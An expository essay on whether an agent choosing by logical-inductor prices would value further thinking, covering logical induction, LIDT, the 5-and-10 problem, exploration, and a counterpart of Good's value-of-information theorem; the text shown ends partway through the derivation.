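# Whether an agent that chooses by logical-inductor prices would think longer before acting, and when it would stop

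## Background: beliefs that improve by thinking

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that thought alone could settle, such as the value of a distant digit of pi. Suppose an agent may have either two dollars for certain or a ticket that pays ten dollars if the billionth decimal digit of pi is a 7 and nothing otherwise. The offer lasts an hour, and the agent has a computer that can find the digit in that time. If the agent chooses at once, a sensible probability for a 7 is one in ten, so the ticket is worth one dollar and the agent should take the two dollars. If it computes first, it will take the ticket if the digit is a 7 and the two dollars otherwise, so it can expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.80 dollars. Computing therefore looks worth up to eighty cents.

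The standard theory of rational choice does not allow for this reasoning, though almost anyone would use it. In that theory, an agent assigns a probability to every proposition and a utility to every outcome, takes the action with the highest expected utility, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem when it observes something new. If A implies B, the agent must consider B at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to digits of pi. Let φ be the claim that the digit in question is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and the agent must be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ a probability of zero. Philosophers call the requirement that probabilities respect every such implication logical omniscience.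 A logically omniscient agent values the ticket at either ten dollars or nothing from the outset, and the computer can only return an answer the agent was already certain of.

It follows that computing has no value for such an agent. If the computation costs an amount c, then

EU(compute, then choose) = max( EU(ticket), EU(two dollars) ) − c,

which is less than the better of the two immediate choices whenever c is above zero. Wolfgang Schwarz sets a case much like this as an exercise in the textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality*, with an agent who can turn left, turn right, or sit down to calculate which is better. The chapter also brings out how far the ideal lies from anything we know. In chess, either one player has a strategy that guarantees a win or both can force a draw, as Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913, so two ideal Bayesians who cared only about winning would agree to a draw, or one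 would resign, before the first move. A person with ten seconds to name the prime factors of 82,717 for a prize of £100 should simply say "181 and 457".

Thinking loses its value in this way, but observation does not. Suppose a computer runs a known program on an input set by a hidden coin toss. The agent may be unsure of the output because it does not know how the coin landed. Looking at the coin can then improve its bet, and the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a free look never lowers a Bayesian's expected payoff. The agent may also be unsure because it has not worked out what the program does. Bayes' theorem handles the first kind of ignorance, but the law above rules out the second.

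Good had already seen the difficulty in 1950, when he proposed weaker conditions of coherence for reasoners with limited resources. In 1967 L. J. Savage, one of the founders of the theory, illustrated it with a bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, a person would have to compute the digit even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking". The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's question the same year. He judged the problem entirely general and looked for a weaker standard of coherence that an ordinary reasoner could meet.

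A logical inductor is a later answer to the part of the problem that concerns belief. It is a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical and computational claims and revises them as it keeps computing. For example, the claim that a distant digit of pi is 7 can have a probability near 1/10 today and near 0 or 1 much later. An agent with these probabilities could act on today's or wait for better ones, but it has only today's to judge whether better ones would justify the delay. The part that concerns choice is therefore still open: whether the agent would value waiting, and when it would stop thinking and act.

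### Prices, proofs and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues define logical inductors using a stock market. The definition starts with a formal language that can express arithmetic and a theory Γ in that language, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Each sentence φ of the language has a share worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A market is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, where P_n(φ) is the price of a φ-share on day n, a rational number between 0 and 1. Prices represent beliefs, so P_n(φ) = 0.75 means that on day n the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75 percent.

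A "day" here is a stage of computation with no fixed length. One can picture the reasoner recording its beliefs in an enormous spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Writing its beliefs out separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could infer with more work. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they must count the terms in a long sum of ones before they know whether it is even, so that answer belongs in a later column.

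The reasoner learns established facts from a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D_1, D_2, D_3, ..., each containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database could also serve as one. The reasoner's task is to put good prices on sentences whose proofs have not yet arrived and may not arrive for a very long time.

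Prices are good if no trader can make a fortune from them. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. Each strategy turns the prices up to and including that day into a list of purchases and sales at that day's prices. If φ costs 40 cents on day 7 and ψ costs 30 cents, a trader that buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ pays 60 cents. Only efficiently computable traders count, meaning those whose strategy for day n can be written out in time polynomial in n.

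The size of each order must also vary continuously with the prices. This matters for sentences about their own prices, such as one that is true exactly if its price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was not, no price would balance the market. If a trader's orders vary continuously, and they buy at one price and sell at another, they must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. In the long run the price of such a sentence approaches 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell on which side it will fall.

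Now suppose that a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and that a trader buys one share a day. Until the day t on which the deductive process delivers a proof, the trader has at most t × 50 cents at risk. From then on every share is certainly worth a dollar, and each further purchase adds 50 cents of profit, without end. This is exploitation, and the formal definition generalises it. Call an assignment of true or false to every sentence a *world*, and call a world *plausible on day n* if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in D_n true. Let T_i be the trader's order on day i, with the cash paid or received included, and let W(T_1 + … + T_n) be what all the orders up to day n are worth in the world W. The trader exploits the market, relative to the deductive process D, if the set of values

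{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words the possible losses have a limit and the possible gains have none. The *logical induction criterion* is then short: a market meets it, relative to D, when no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to D. A logical inductor is any market that meets the criterion.

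This definition builds on the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to defend the ordinary laws of probability. According to the argument, anyone who breaks those laws will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. This standard is too strict for logic, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the client does not know can construct such a set of bets, so only a logically omniscient client is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by limiting the bookmaker to polynomial time and by counting the client as irrational only if the bookmaker's profits grow without bound. A logical inductor may therefore lose some money to better-informed traders, and this weaker standard allows uncertainty about a digit of pi to be rational.

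Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable market of this kind for every deductive process. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders as the days pass and sets each day's prices so that the simulated traders, taken together, cannot exploit the market. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, and it does not pick out the questions that are relevant to a decision.

Two consequences of the criterion matter for the bet. First, the price of every sentence converges to a limit, since otherwise a trader could profit endlessly by buying low and selling high. Second, that limit is 1 for every theorem of Γ and 0 for every sentence that Γ refutes. If the price of a proven theorem stayed at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain five cents on each. A finite computation decides whether the billionth digit of pi is a 7, so the price of that claim must converge to 0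 or 1. Neither result determines how soon this happens or how the price moves on the way.

### Expected values and later days

To compare actions, an agent needs expected payoffs as well as probabilities of sentences. Ordinary probability theory represents a payoff as a random variable. The counterpart here is a *logically uncertain variable*, a formula X that, provably in Γ, picks out exactly one number. One example is "the output of program f on input 7", provided that f always halts. Another is "1 if the billionth digit of pi is a 7, and 0 otherwise", which is the ticket's payoff in units of ten dollars. The number is fixed, but the reasoner may be very uncertain about it. For simplicity, the definitions cover variables with values between 0 and 1, and one can rescale other bounded payoffs to fit.

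The expected value of X on day n, written E_n(X), comes from the prices of n sentences about X:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [ P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n") ].

On day 4, for instance, the relevant sentences are "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4". If their prices are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, then E_4(X) = 2.4/4 = 0.6. This average always lies between 0 and 1, as X does. A more obvious definition would multiply each possible value of X by the price of the claim that X has that value, then add the results. That sum could exceed 1, because an inductor's early prices may not yet reflect that X has only one value, and it could put high prices on several incompatible claims. The number of sentences rises by one each day, a choice that Garrabrant and colleagues describe as fairly arbitrary.

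Comparing a choice made now with one made later also requires a way to name the later day. A *deferral function* f assigns to each day n a later day f(n) that can be computed in time polynomial in f(n) itself. The functions n + 1, 2n and 2 to the power n all qualify. The condition guarantees only that by day f(n), a polynomial-time trader can work out that day n's question was put off to that day. So f(n) can be arbitrarily far after n, for example late enough for some enormous computation connected with question n to have finished.

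### Why the guarantees concern sequences

Most results about logical inductors hold up to an error that tends to 0 as the days go by. For two sequences of numbers, x_n ≈ y_n means that x_n − y_n tends to 0 as n grows. Similarly, x_n ≳ y_n means that x_n is approximately at least y_n: it may fall below y_n, but only by an amount that tends to 0 (formally, the limit inferior of x_n − y_n is at least 0). The theorems on an inductor's trust in its own later prices use both signs.

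A statement of this form places no constraint on any particular day, and for logical inductors this follows from the definition, not just from the limits of what has been proved. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor remains one if every price on its 23rd day is set to zero. Bad prices on one day give traders only a finite gain, and a market counts as exploited only if a trader's gain grows without limit. A mistake therefore violates the criterion only if a trader can keep profiting from it, which requires an endless supply of questions on which the market goes wrong in a recognisable way.

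The guarantees therefore concern P_n(φ_n), the price on day n of the n-th sentence in a sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …. The sequence must be efficiently computable, meaning that a program can write out φ_n in time polynomial in n, because a trader has to name a sentence in order to trade in it. Deciding whether φ_n is true may take much longer. If every φ_n is a theorem, then P_n(φ_n) ≈ 1 however long the proofs are, because otherwise a trader could profit on one theorem after another by buying whenever the price lagged. Garrabrant and colleagues liken the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas could begin to trust the next ones before he had proofs of them.

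Digits of pi call for a different theorem, since some of the claims are true and others false. Let φ_n be the claim that the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which outgrows any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Writing φ_n down is easy, but checking it is infeasible for all but the smallest n. Suppose the digits at these positions look random to traders, meaning that no rule computed efficiently from n and the market's prices selects an infinite subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then P_n(φ_n) ≈ 0.1. Otherwise, a trader who knew only the frequency could profit by repeatedly buying below ten cents or selling above it. The price of each claim will still go to 0 or 1 eventually, once computing that digit becomes feasible. The randomness is an assumption, though few mathematicians would doubt it.

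The theorem gives the "sensible" one in ten from the original bet only for a series of bets. Suppose that on day n an agent receives the n-th offer, which concerns the digit at position Ack(n, n) instead of the billionth, and may choose either on day n or on day f(n). For large n, the ticket's price per dollar of payout is close to 0.10 on day n and, if f(n) is late enough, close to 0 or 1 on day f(n). For any margin of error, there is a day N after which the prices stay within it, but the theorem gives no way to find N. It implies nothing about a single offer on the billionth digit.

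## Turning the day's prices into a choice

The simplest way to make an agent out of a logical inductor is logical inductor decision theory, or LIDT. The agent starts with a finite list of actions and a utility scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It runs the inductor up to day n, calculates each action's expected utility under that day's prices, and takes the action with the highest. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, remarks that the rule itself needs only this comparison, since the inductor has already done most of the computation. The hard part is defining an action's expected utility, and there are two ways to do it.

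### Two ways to value an action

In some decisions a formula fixes the payoff of each action, whatever the agent does. Write U_a for the payoff of action a. Each U_a is then a logically uncertain variable, and the agent takes

A_n = the action a with the largest E_n(U_a).

We can call this the fixed-payoff form of LIDT. It applies to the bet on the billionth digit of pi. In units of ten dollars, the sure payment is worth 0.2 and the ticket's expected value is the price of "the digit is a 7", so an agent with a price near 0.1 takes the two dollars. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between 0.6 for certain and an option that pays the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, a 0 or a 1. The sure 0.6 is the intuitive choice. If an LIDT agent faces a sequence of such offers and the digits look random to traders, the prices approach one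 half, and from some day on the agent always takes the 0.6.

The same form covers decisions that depend on another program's behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, takes φ to be the claim that an opponent will cooperate, so the price of φ gives a bounded agent a degree of confidence in it before any proof arrives. Suppose the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the opponent is a fixed program that takes no account of the agent, and φ has price q, then cooperating is worth 0.6q and defecting is worth 0.2 + 0.8q. Defecting is worth more at every q, so LIDT always defects.

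This form guards against mispricing because the deductive process eventually settles the payoff of every action, including those the agent did not take. Traders who misprice the ticket lose money even if the agent never buys one.

But the agent does not always have a separate formula for each action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares a person playing a video game with an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The player can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and ask what any input would produce. The embedded agent has only one world, in which it takes one action, and no program in that world outputs what the agent would get if it took a different one. The agent can still write down a single utility U and its own action A_n, which are both outputs of programs, and ask for the expected value of U given that A_n = a.

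Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ in the usual way, as P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ), capped at 1 in case the market has not yet learned how "and" works. Putting these prices into the formula for expected values gives

E_n(U | A_n = a) = (1/n) × [ P_n("U > 0" | "A_n = a") + … + P_n("U > (n−1)/n" | "A_n = a") ],

and the conditional form of LIDT takes the action for which this is largest. On day 4, for example, suppose "A_4 = a" costs 0.4, and the claims that the agent takes a *and* that U exceeds 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 cost 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The conditional prices are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and the action is worth 0.75. The agent's program here consults prices of sentences about that same program, but this is harmless, because the market sets the day's prices without running the agent's choice for that day.

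*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* also gives a Dutch-book argument that the conditional form is the right one in general. When an agent's expectations about what would happen if it acted differ from its expectations conditional on acting, a bookmaker can profit from the gap. The post concedes that agents that rely on conditional expectations do silly things in a case called Troll Bridge. They can also go wrong in a much simpler case.

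### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, sets the utility on day n at U_n = A_n/10, where A_n is the amount taken, so taking the 5 is worth 0.5 and taking the 10 is worth 1. The agent takes the 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) is greater than E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and otherwise takes the 10. Garrabrant shows that for some logical inductors the agent ends up taking the 5.

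The construction starts with a market in which one trader has most of the money. Every day this trader places conditional bets that hold the estimated value of taking the 5 near 0.5 and the estimated value of taking the 10 near 0. To hold the second value down, it in effect sells shares in "A_n = 10 and U_n > x" for different thresholds x. The agent compares the two values and takes the 5. The trader loses no money, because its bets about the 5 were accurate and the shares it sold pay nothing when the agent doesn't take the 10, so it can do the same the next day. Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process settles each day's action and payoff by the following day, but if it is slower, the construction still works on a sparser sequence of days.

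This market does not break the rules for a logical inductor, even though the theory proves that taking the 10 yields 1, because the value of the 10 is a ratio of two tiny prices. Suppose "A_n = 10" costs a tenth of a cent. If "A_n = 10 and U_n > x" also costs a tenth of a cent for every x, the 10 is worth 1, as it should be. If those shares cost nothing, the 10 is worth 0. The criterion requires only that the two prices approach each other as n grows, which happens whenever both go to zero, whatever their ratio. A rival trader could buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one without risk of loss, but would earn at most the price of "A_n = 10" per pair. If that price shrinks quickly enough, the rival's total profit stays finite.

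If an action's price were exactly zero, the ratio would be 0/0. Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional price to 1 in that case, for convenience in their proofs. The action the agent is surest to avoid would then look as good as an action can be, so the agent would take it. A price slightly above zero avoids this, and the wealthy trader can arrange such a price.

In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat points out that an inductor would solve this particular example if its prices always respected the rules of propositional logic and gave probability 1 to whatever the deductive process had already proved. "If A_n = 10 then U_n = 1" has a short proof. If that sentence has price 1 and the prices are consistent, "A_n = 10 and U_n is not 1" must have price 0, so taking the 10 is still valued at 1 however unlikely the agent is to take it. Eisenstat adds that the example is only an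 illustration. An agent needs a logical inductor when it lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and must generalise from experience.

More thinking does not fix the error either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that reasons with proofs instead of prices. It spends a set time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "taking the 5 yields x, and taking the 10 yields y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0".

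If P had a proof, an agent with enough time would find it and take the 5. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true in logic. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's theory can prove this by the same reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a theory that proves this also proves P itself. P therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the 5, while one that stopped early would have taken the 10.

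The agent that uses prices won't necessarily fail in this way, because the result depends on the inductor. But if it does fail, its later prices give it no reason to change.

### Exploration

The wealthy trader keeps its money because its bets on the 10 are never settled. One commenter on Garrabrant's post proposed changing the market so that the price of each possible action is always at least ε, some small positive number. Eisenstat replied that this would not be enough, because the trader's bets are void unless the agent takes the 10. The trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, and a minimum price does not ensure that.

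*Exploration* means taking each action on rare occasions that the inductor cannot foresee. The agent can do this without a coin by using sentences that refer to their own prices. In the talk *What would I do?*, Garrabrant describes an agent that does the opposite of what it predicts, going left if the price of "I go left" is below one half and right otherwise. "I go left" thus behaves like the sentence that is true exactly if its price today is below one half. Its price tends to one half, and no efficient trader can tell which way the agent will go. The agent's choices are not quite like fair coin flips, because it may go left many times in a row. The proportion of left turns need not converge to one half, though it comes arbitrarily close infinitely often, and the same holds on any subsequence of days that is easy to compute.

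Garrabrant's repaired agent for the 5-and-10 problem puts two clauses of this kind in front of the old rule:

- if P_n("A_n = 5") < ε, take the 5;
- if P_n("A_n = 10") < ε, take the 10;
- otherwise, take whichever has the higher conditional expected utility.

Suppose the wealthy trader still holds the value of the 10 near zero. The last clause then favours the 5, so the agent takes the 10 exactly when the price of "A_n = 10" is below ε. Because the sentence's truth depends on its own price, the price settles close to ε. Every so often the price dips below ε, the agent takes the 10, and the trader has to pay out on every share it sold. This repeats until the trader runs out of money. The value of the 10 then rises towards 1, and the agent eventually takes the 10 on all but a fraction of about ε of the days.

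If one of the actions is a catastrophe and the agent makes many decisions, exploring with a fixed ε will sooner or later bring the catastrophe about. Garrabrant agreed with a questioner at the talk that the device is "awful". Shrinking ε as the days pass also fails, at any rate that is quick to compute. A rich trader can pick days so far apart that the values of ε on them add up to a finite sum, and on those days keep buying "I take this action" until its price is just above ε. The exploration clause then never fires on those days, and the trader's total loss is bounded. Its allies can hold the conditional values wherever they like.

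*Density Zero Exploration* proposes a remedy, which it credits to Garrabrant. For every efficiently computable set X of days, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k on the k-th day in X, where the weights p(X) add up to 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the expected number of exploration days in each infinite X is infinite, although the probability of exploring on day n goes to zero. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* raised the worry that this fails if information about whether the agent explored reaches the market only after long delays, because the traders meant to enforce the exploration rate could run up unlimited debts while they wait. The objection was later withdrawn for cases where the delay has a computable bound.

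Other designs avoid conditional prices but also need something like exploration. Oesterheld and colleagues use hypotheses that each pair a recommended action with a promised reward. Their agent estimates its own reward, and on average this estimate may not exceed what it gets. If a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the estimate, the agent may go on rejecting it only if it also keeps trying the recommended action and the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. In the 5-and-10 problem, one hypothesis is "take the 10 and get 1". An agent that always took the 5 could not estimate more than about 0.5, so it would have to test this hypothesis, and the hypothesis would pass every test. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, proposes keeping a separate set of prices for each possible action but judging traders only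 by the action taken. He expects the old error to survive, which is unsurprising because the prices for untaken actions still go untested.

### Unforeseen and foreseen actions

Exploration gives the agent evidence about an action it took when its prices did not foresee it. Sometimes the agent needs to know what follows from an action that its prices do foresee, and this is the first of Garrabrant's two obstacles. (The other concerns agents that would gain by not acting on something they know.) He changes the utility to

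U_n = ( A_n + 100 × P_n("A_n = 5") ) / 1000.

The agent still gets a little more for taking the 10, but it gets far more if the day's prices predict that it will take the 5. With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are as follows.

| Price of "A_n = 5" | Agent takes the 5 | Agent takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that always expected to take the 5, and nearly always did, would get about 0.104 a day. But on its rare days of exploration it would take the 10 while the price of "A_n = 5" was still 0.99, and would get 0.109. The agent would learn that the 10 pays more and switch to it. The price would then fall to 0.01 and the payoff to 0.011. Exploration cannot bring the agent back, because exploring the 5 at that price gets it only 0.006. The agent loses about nine tenths of what it could have had, although all its conditional expectations are accurate.

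Garrabrant likens the case to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a box only if it foresees that the agent will leave a smaller sum on the table. Here the day's prices are the predictor, so the predictor has exactly the same information as the agent. By the time the agent chooses, it can look up P_n("A_n = 5"), and neither choice will change that number. The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If the two begin by cooperating, the agent's occasional random defections surprise the opponent and earn the agent a high payoff. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it.

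*Predictable Exploration* finds that if the agent explores in a way that others, including the inductor, can foresee, exploration no longer constrains the conditional values. The price of every action except the predicted one goes to zero, and the values conditional on those other actions may again be anything.

On day m, it is hard to foresee whether a clause such as "P_m("A = 10") < ε" will fire, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that such a sentence is easy to get right later, given enough computing power to work out day m's price precisely. So if an agent bases its exploration on day m's prices but keeps thinking until a much later day n, its new prices can reveal what it is about to do. Its exploration clause therefore has to refer to the prices on which it finally acts. An agent that does not explore lacks this protection. The longer its inductor runs, the better it may predict its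 own action, and the less reliable its conditional values for the untaken actions become. In the fixed-payoff form, later prices can be more accurate about each action's payoff, but in the conditional form they may also be more accurate about the choice itself, which removes the basis for comparing the actions.

### The missing option

None of this affects when the agent acts, because LIDT as stated doesn't let it choose the day. The number n both identifies the decision and fixes how long the inductor has run, so whoever builds the agent settles the day of action in advance. In Demski's account, the agent on day n also cares only about the decision in front of it, not about any total over the sequence.

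In the earlier bet on pi, LIDT takes the two dollars if it is run to a day when the ticket's price is still 0.1, and takes the ticket if it is run to a day when the computation has finished and the digit has turned out to be a 7. In neither case does the agent compare acting that day with acting on another day, and the eighty cents that an hour's computing seemed to be worth does not enter its calculation. The inductor does not make the comparison for the agent either, since it does not single out the questions on which a decision depends.

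So an agent that follows LIDT neither seeks nor avoids further thought, because the rule ranks only the actions on its list, here "take the ticket" and "take the two dollars". Its prices can determine whether it would rather think longer only if the list also includes "wait", with its own expected payoff.

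## Putting a price on waiting

Suppose we add the action "choose on day m, by that day's prices" to the agent's list for question n, where m = f(n) and f is a deferral function. Its payoff is that of whichever action the agent chooses on day m. The inductor and the decision rule are both programs, so this payoff is a logically uncertain variable, and day n's prices give it an expected value. The value of waiting is that expected value minus the largest E_n(U_a), the best the agent can expect by acting at once. For now, we assume that neither thinking nor delay changes any action's payoff.

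### Good's theorem on free evidence

For a Bayesian who waits for evidence rather than for the results of its own thinking, the value of waiting is never negative. The theorem is usually credited to Good (1967), but Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had proved it in 1931, and that Ramsey also knew it and left it in his notes.

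Suppose an agent will have to choose one option from a list. Before choosing, it may learn at no cost which of the propositions E_1, …, E_k is true, where exactly one of them is. When it learns one, it conditions on it, as Bayes' theorem requires. Let o* be the option that looks best now. After learning E_i, the agent will take the option with the highest expected utility given E_i, and this is at least as high as the expected utility of o* given E_i. Weighting each case by its probability and adding up gives

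EU(learn, then choose) = Σ_i P(E_i) × max_o EU(o | E_i) ≥ Σ_i P(E_i) × EU(o* | E_i) = EU(o*).

The last step holds because an expected value is the average of the conditional expected values. The inequality is strict if the agent gives positive probability to learning a proposition that would make o* no longer the best choice.

True evidence can mislead an agent and still be worth gathering. In one of Pettigrew's examples, the weather is sunny, windy or rainy, each with probability one third. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so the agent stays in. If it learns that there is no rain, going out is worth 10 on average, so it goes out. On a windy day it then gets 6, when it would have got 8 without the evidence. But before the agent knows the answer, asking whether it is raining has an expected value of 2/3 × 10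 + 1/3 × 8, or about 9.3. That is more than the 8 it gets by not asking, so it should ask.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, single out two of the theorem's assumptions: gathering the information must not lower the agent's payoff, and the states of the world must not depend on what the agent does. (They also prove a similar theorem for an agent that pauses to clarify its values.) The agent must also maximise expected utility. Some people put more weight on certainty than expected utility theory allows, as in the pair of lottery choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953, and Pettigrew shows that such people will sometimes prefer not to get the information.

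The most important assumption here is that the agent learns which one of a fixed set of mutually exclusive propositions is true. Pettigrew describes a handkerchief that is rose, teal or ochre, each with probability one third. If you ask its owner about the colour, he will answer "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. His answer is always true, but the two possible answers overlap because both include teal. You may then take a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before you ask, the gamble is worth −1/3, so you would refuse it. If you then simply condition on either answer, teal has probability one half, the gamble seems worth 1/2, and you accept. You can therefore foresee that asking will lead you to accept a gamble on which you now expect to lose.

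Good's proof does not apply directly to a logical inductor. No fixed list of propositions describes what more thinking might reveal, and the inductor does not revise its prices by conditioning. Its prices on any given day may also violate the laws of probability, so the last step of the proof, where the conditional expectations average out to the unconditional one, is not justified. That step needs a replacement, and the only candidate is a relation between today's prices and later ones.

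### How today's prices relate to later ones

The inductor is a program, so its own expected value for X on day m is a number that some computation outputs. It is a logically uncertain variable in its own right, and day n's prices can estimate it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.12.1) that for every efficiently computable sequence of variables X_n with values between 0 and 1,

E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n( E_m(X_n) ), where m = f(n).

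Theorem 4.12.2 is the same result for probabilities: P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n( P_m(φ_n) ). A logical inductor will not keep believing that some variables are low while expecting to learn tomorrow that they are high. The person with the handkerchief question is in that position, because they give teal a probability of one third today and are certain to give it one half after asking.

The proof has two steps. First, the inductor estimates its own current estimates accurately, so on day m it gives X_n and "the day-m expected value of X_n" nearly the same value. Second, by another theorem, if the inductor will later price the difference between two variables at about zero, it learns to price that difference at about zero when the question first comes up, on day n. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper variable and sell the more expensive one on day n, reverse both trades on day m, and keep the difference,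 on one question after another. The trader has to recognise day m as the day to close its position on question n, so f must be a deferral function.

Expecting your later opinions to match your current ones on average is not enough to make waiting worthwhile. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) studies when to defer to an expert, meaning any source of probabilities, including your own later opinions. It describes an expert whose opinions run against the truth. Either a or b is true, and you give each a probability of 0.5. The expert's probability for a is 0.2 if a is true and 0.8 if b is true. You therefore expect the expert's probability for a to be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as yours. Now suppose you must bet on a or b, winning 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. If you choose, your expected value is 0. If you let the expert choose, you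 lose 1 for certain, because the expert always bets on the false one.

A relation strong enough to exclude such a case must connect the later estimate with the truth on the very occasions when that estimate is high. Theorem 4.12.3 does this. Let w_m be a weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient program calculates from the prices up to day m by a formula continuous in those prices. Then

E_n( X_n × w_m ) ≈ E_n( E_m(X_n) × w_m ).

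The weight w_m picks out the cases of interest. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest treating X_n as the value of a bundle of goods. They set w_m to 1 if the inductor will value the bundle at clearly more than 70 cents on day m, 0 if it will value it at 70 cents or less, and something in between for a narrow band just above 70 cents. Dividing both sides by the expected value of w_m, they read the theorem as saying roughly that the bundle's expected value today, given that the inductor will later value it above 70 cents, equals today's expectation of that later valuation, given the same condition. The contrary expert violates this equality. Suppose X is 1 if a is true and 0 otherwise, and the weight is 1 when the expert thinks a is more likely than not. Before the division, the left side is 0, because the expert favours a only when a is false, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

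Theorem 4.12.4, which they call Self-Trust, applies the idea to single sentences. Let p_n be a probability, and let w_m now be the weight that picks out the occasions when P_m(φ_n) will be above p_n. Then

E_n( 1(φ_n) × w_m ) ≳ p_n × E_n( w_m ),

where 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose an inductor now thinks φ unlikely. If one asks for its probability of φ given that it will later be more than 95 percent sure of φ, the answer will still be about 95 percent or higher.

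### Deriving the value of waiting

A counterpart of Good's theorem follows from Garrabrant and colleagues' results in a few steps. They do not draw a conclusion about choice from these theorems, and they say their algorithm does not make decisions.

The agent has a fixed, finite list of actions, with payoffs U_a between 0 and 1 that formulas determine in advance. (Strictly, each U_a is a sequence with one payoff for each question n. It is also convenient to let f be strictly increasing, so that no later day has to serve two questions.) Let v_a = E_m(U_a) be the value of action a under day m's prices, and let M be the largest of these values. An agent that follows LIDT on day m takes an action with v_a = M. Replace this with a softer rule that spreads the choice over every action within a small margin ε of the best:

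w_a = max(0, v_a − M + ε) / Σ_b max(0, v_b − M + ε).

These weights add up to 1, and they vary continuously with the prices, since the sum underneath is never less than ε. If the margin is 0.1 and three actions have the values 0.70, 0.65 and 0.40 on day m, their weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The agent can divide its stake in these proportions, or draw one action at random with these probabilities. Either way, waiting is worth W = Σ_a U_a × w_a, and today's prices value it like this:

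1. E_n(W) ≈ Σ_a E_n( U_a × w_a ), because a logical inductor's expected values add up in the ordinary way, with a vanishing error.
2. Σ_a E_n( U_a × w_a ) ≈ Σ_a E_n( v_a × w_a ), by Theorem 4.12.3, applied to each action in turn.
3. Σ_a E_n( v_a × w_a ) ≳ E_n(M) − ε. Only actions within ε of the best have any weight, so the weighted average of the v_a can never fall more than ε below M. This is provable, and an inductor's expected values come to respect inequalities that always hold.
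4. E_n(M) ≳ max_a E_n(U_a). M is at least as large as every v_a, and E_n(v_a) ≈ E_n(U_a) by Theorem 4.12.1.

Putting the steps together,

E_n(W) ≳ max_a E_n(U_a) − ε.

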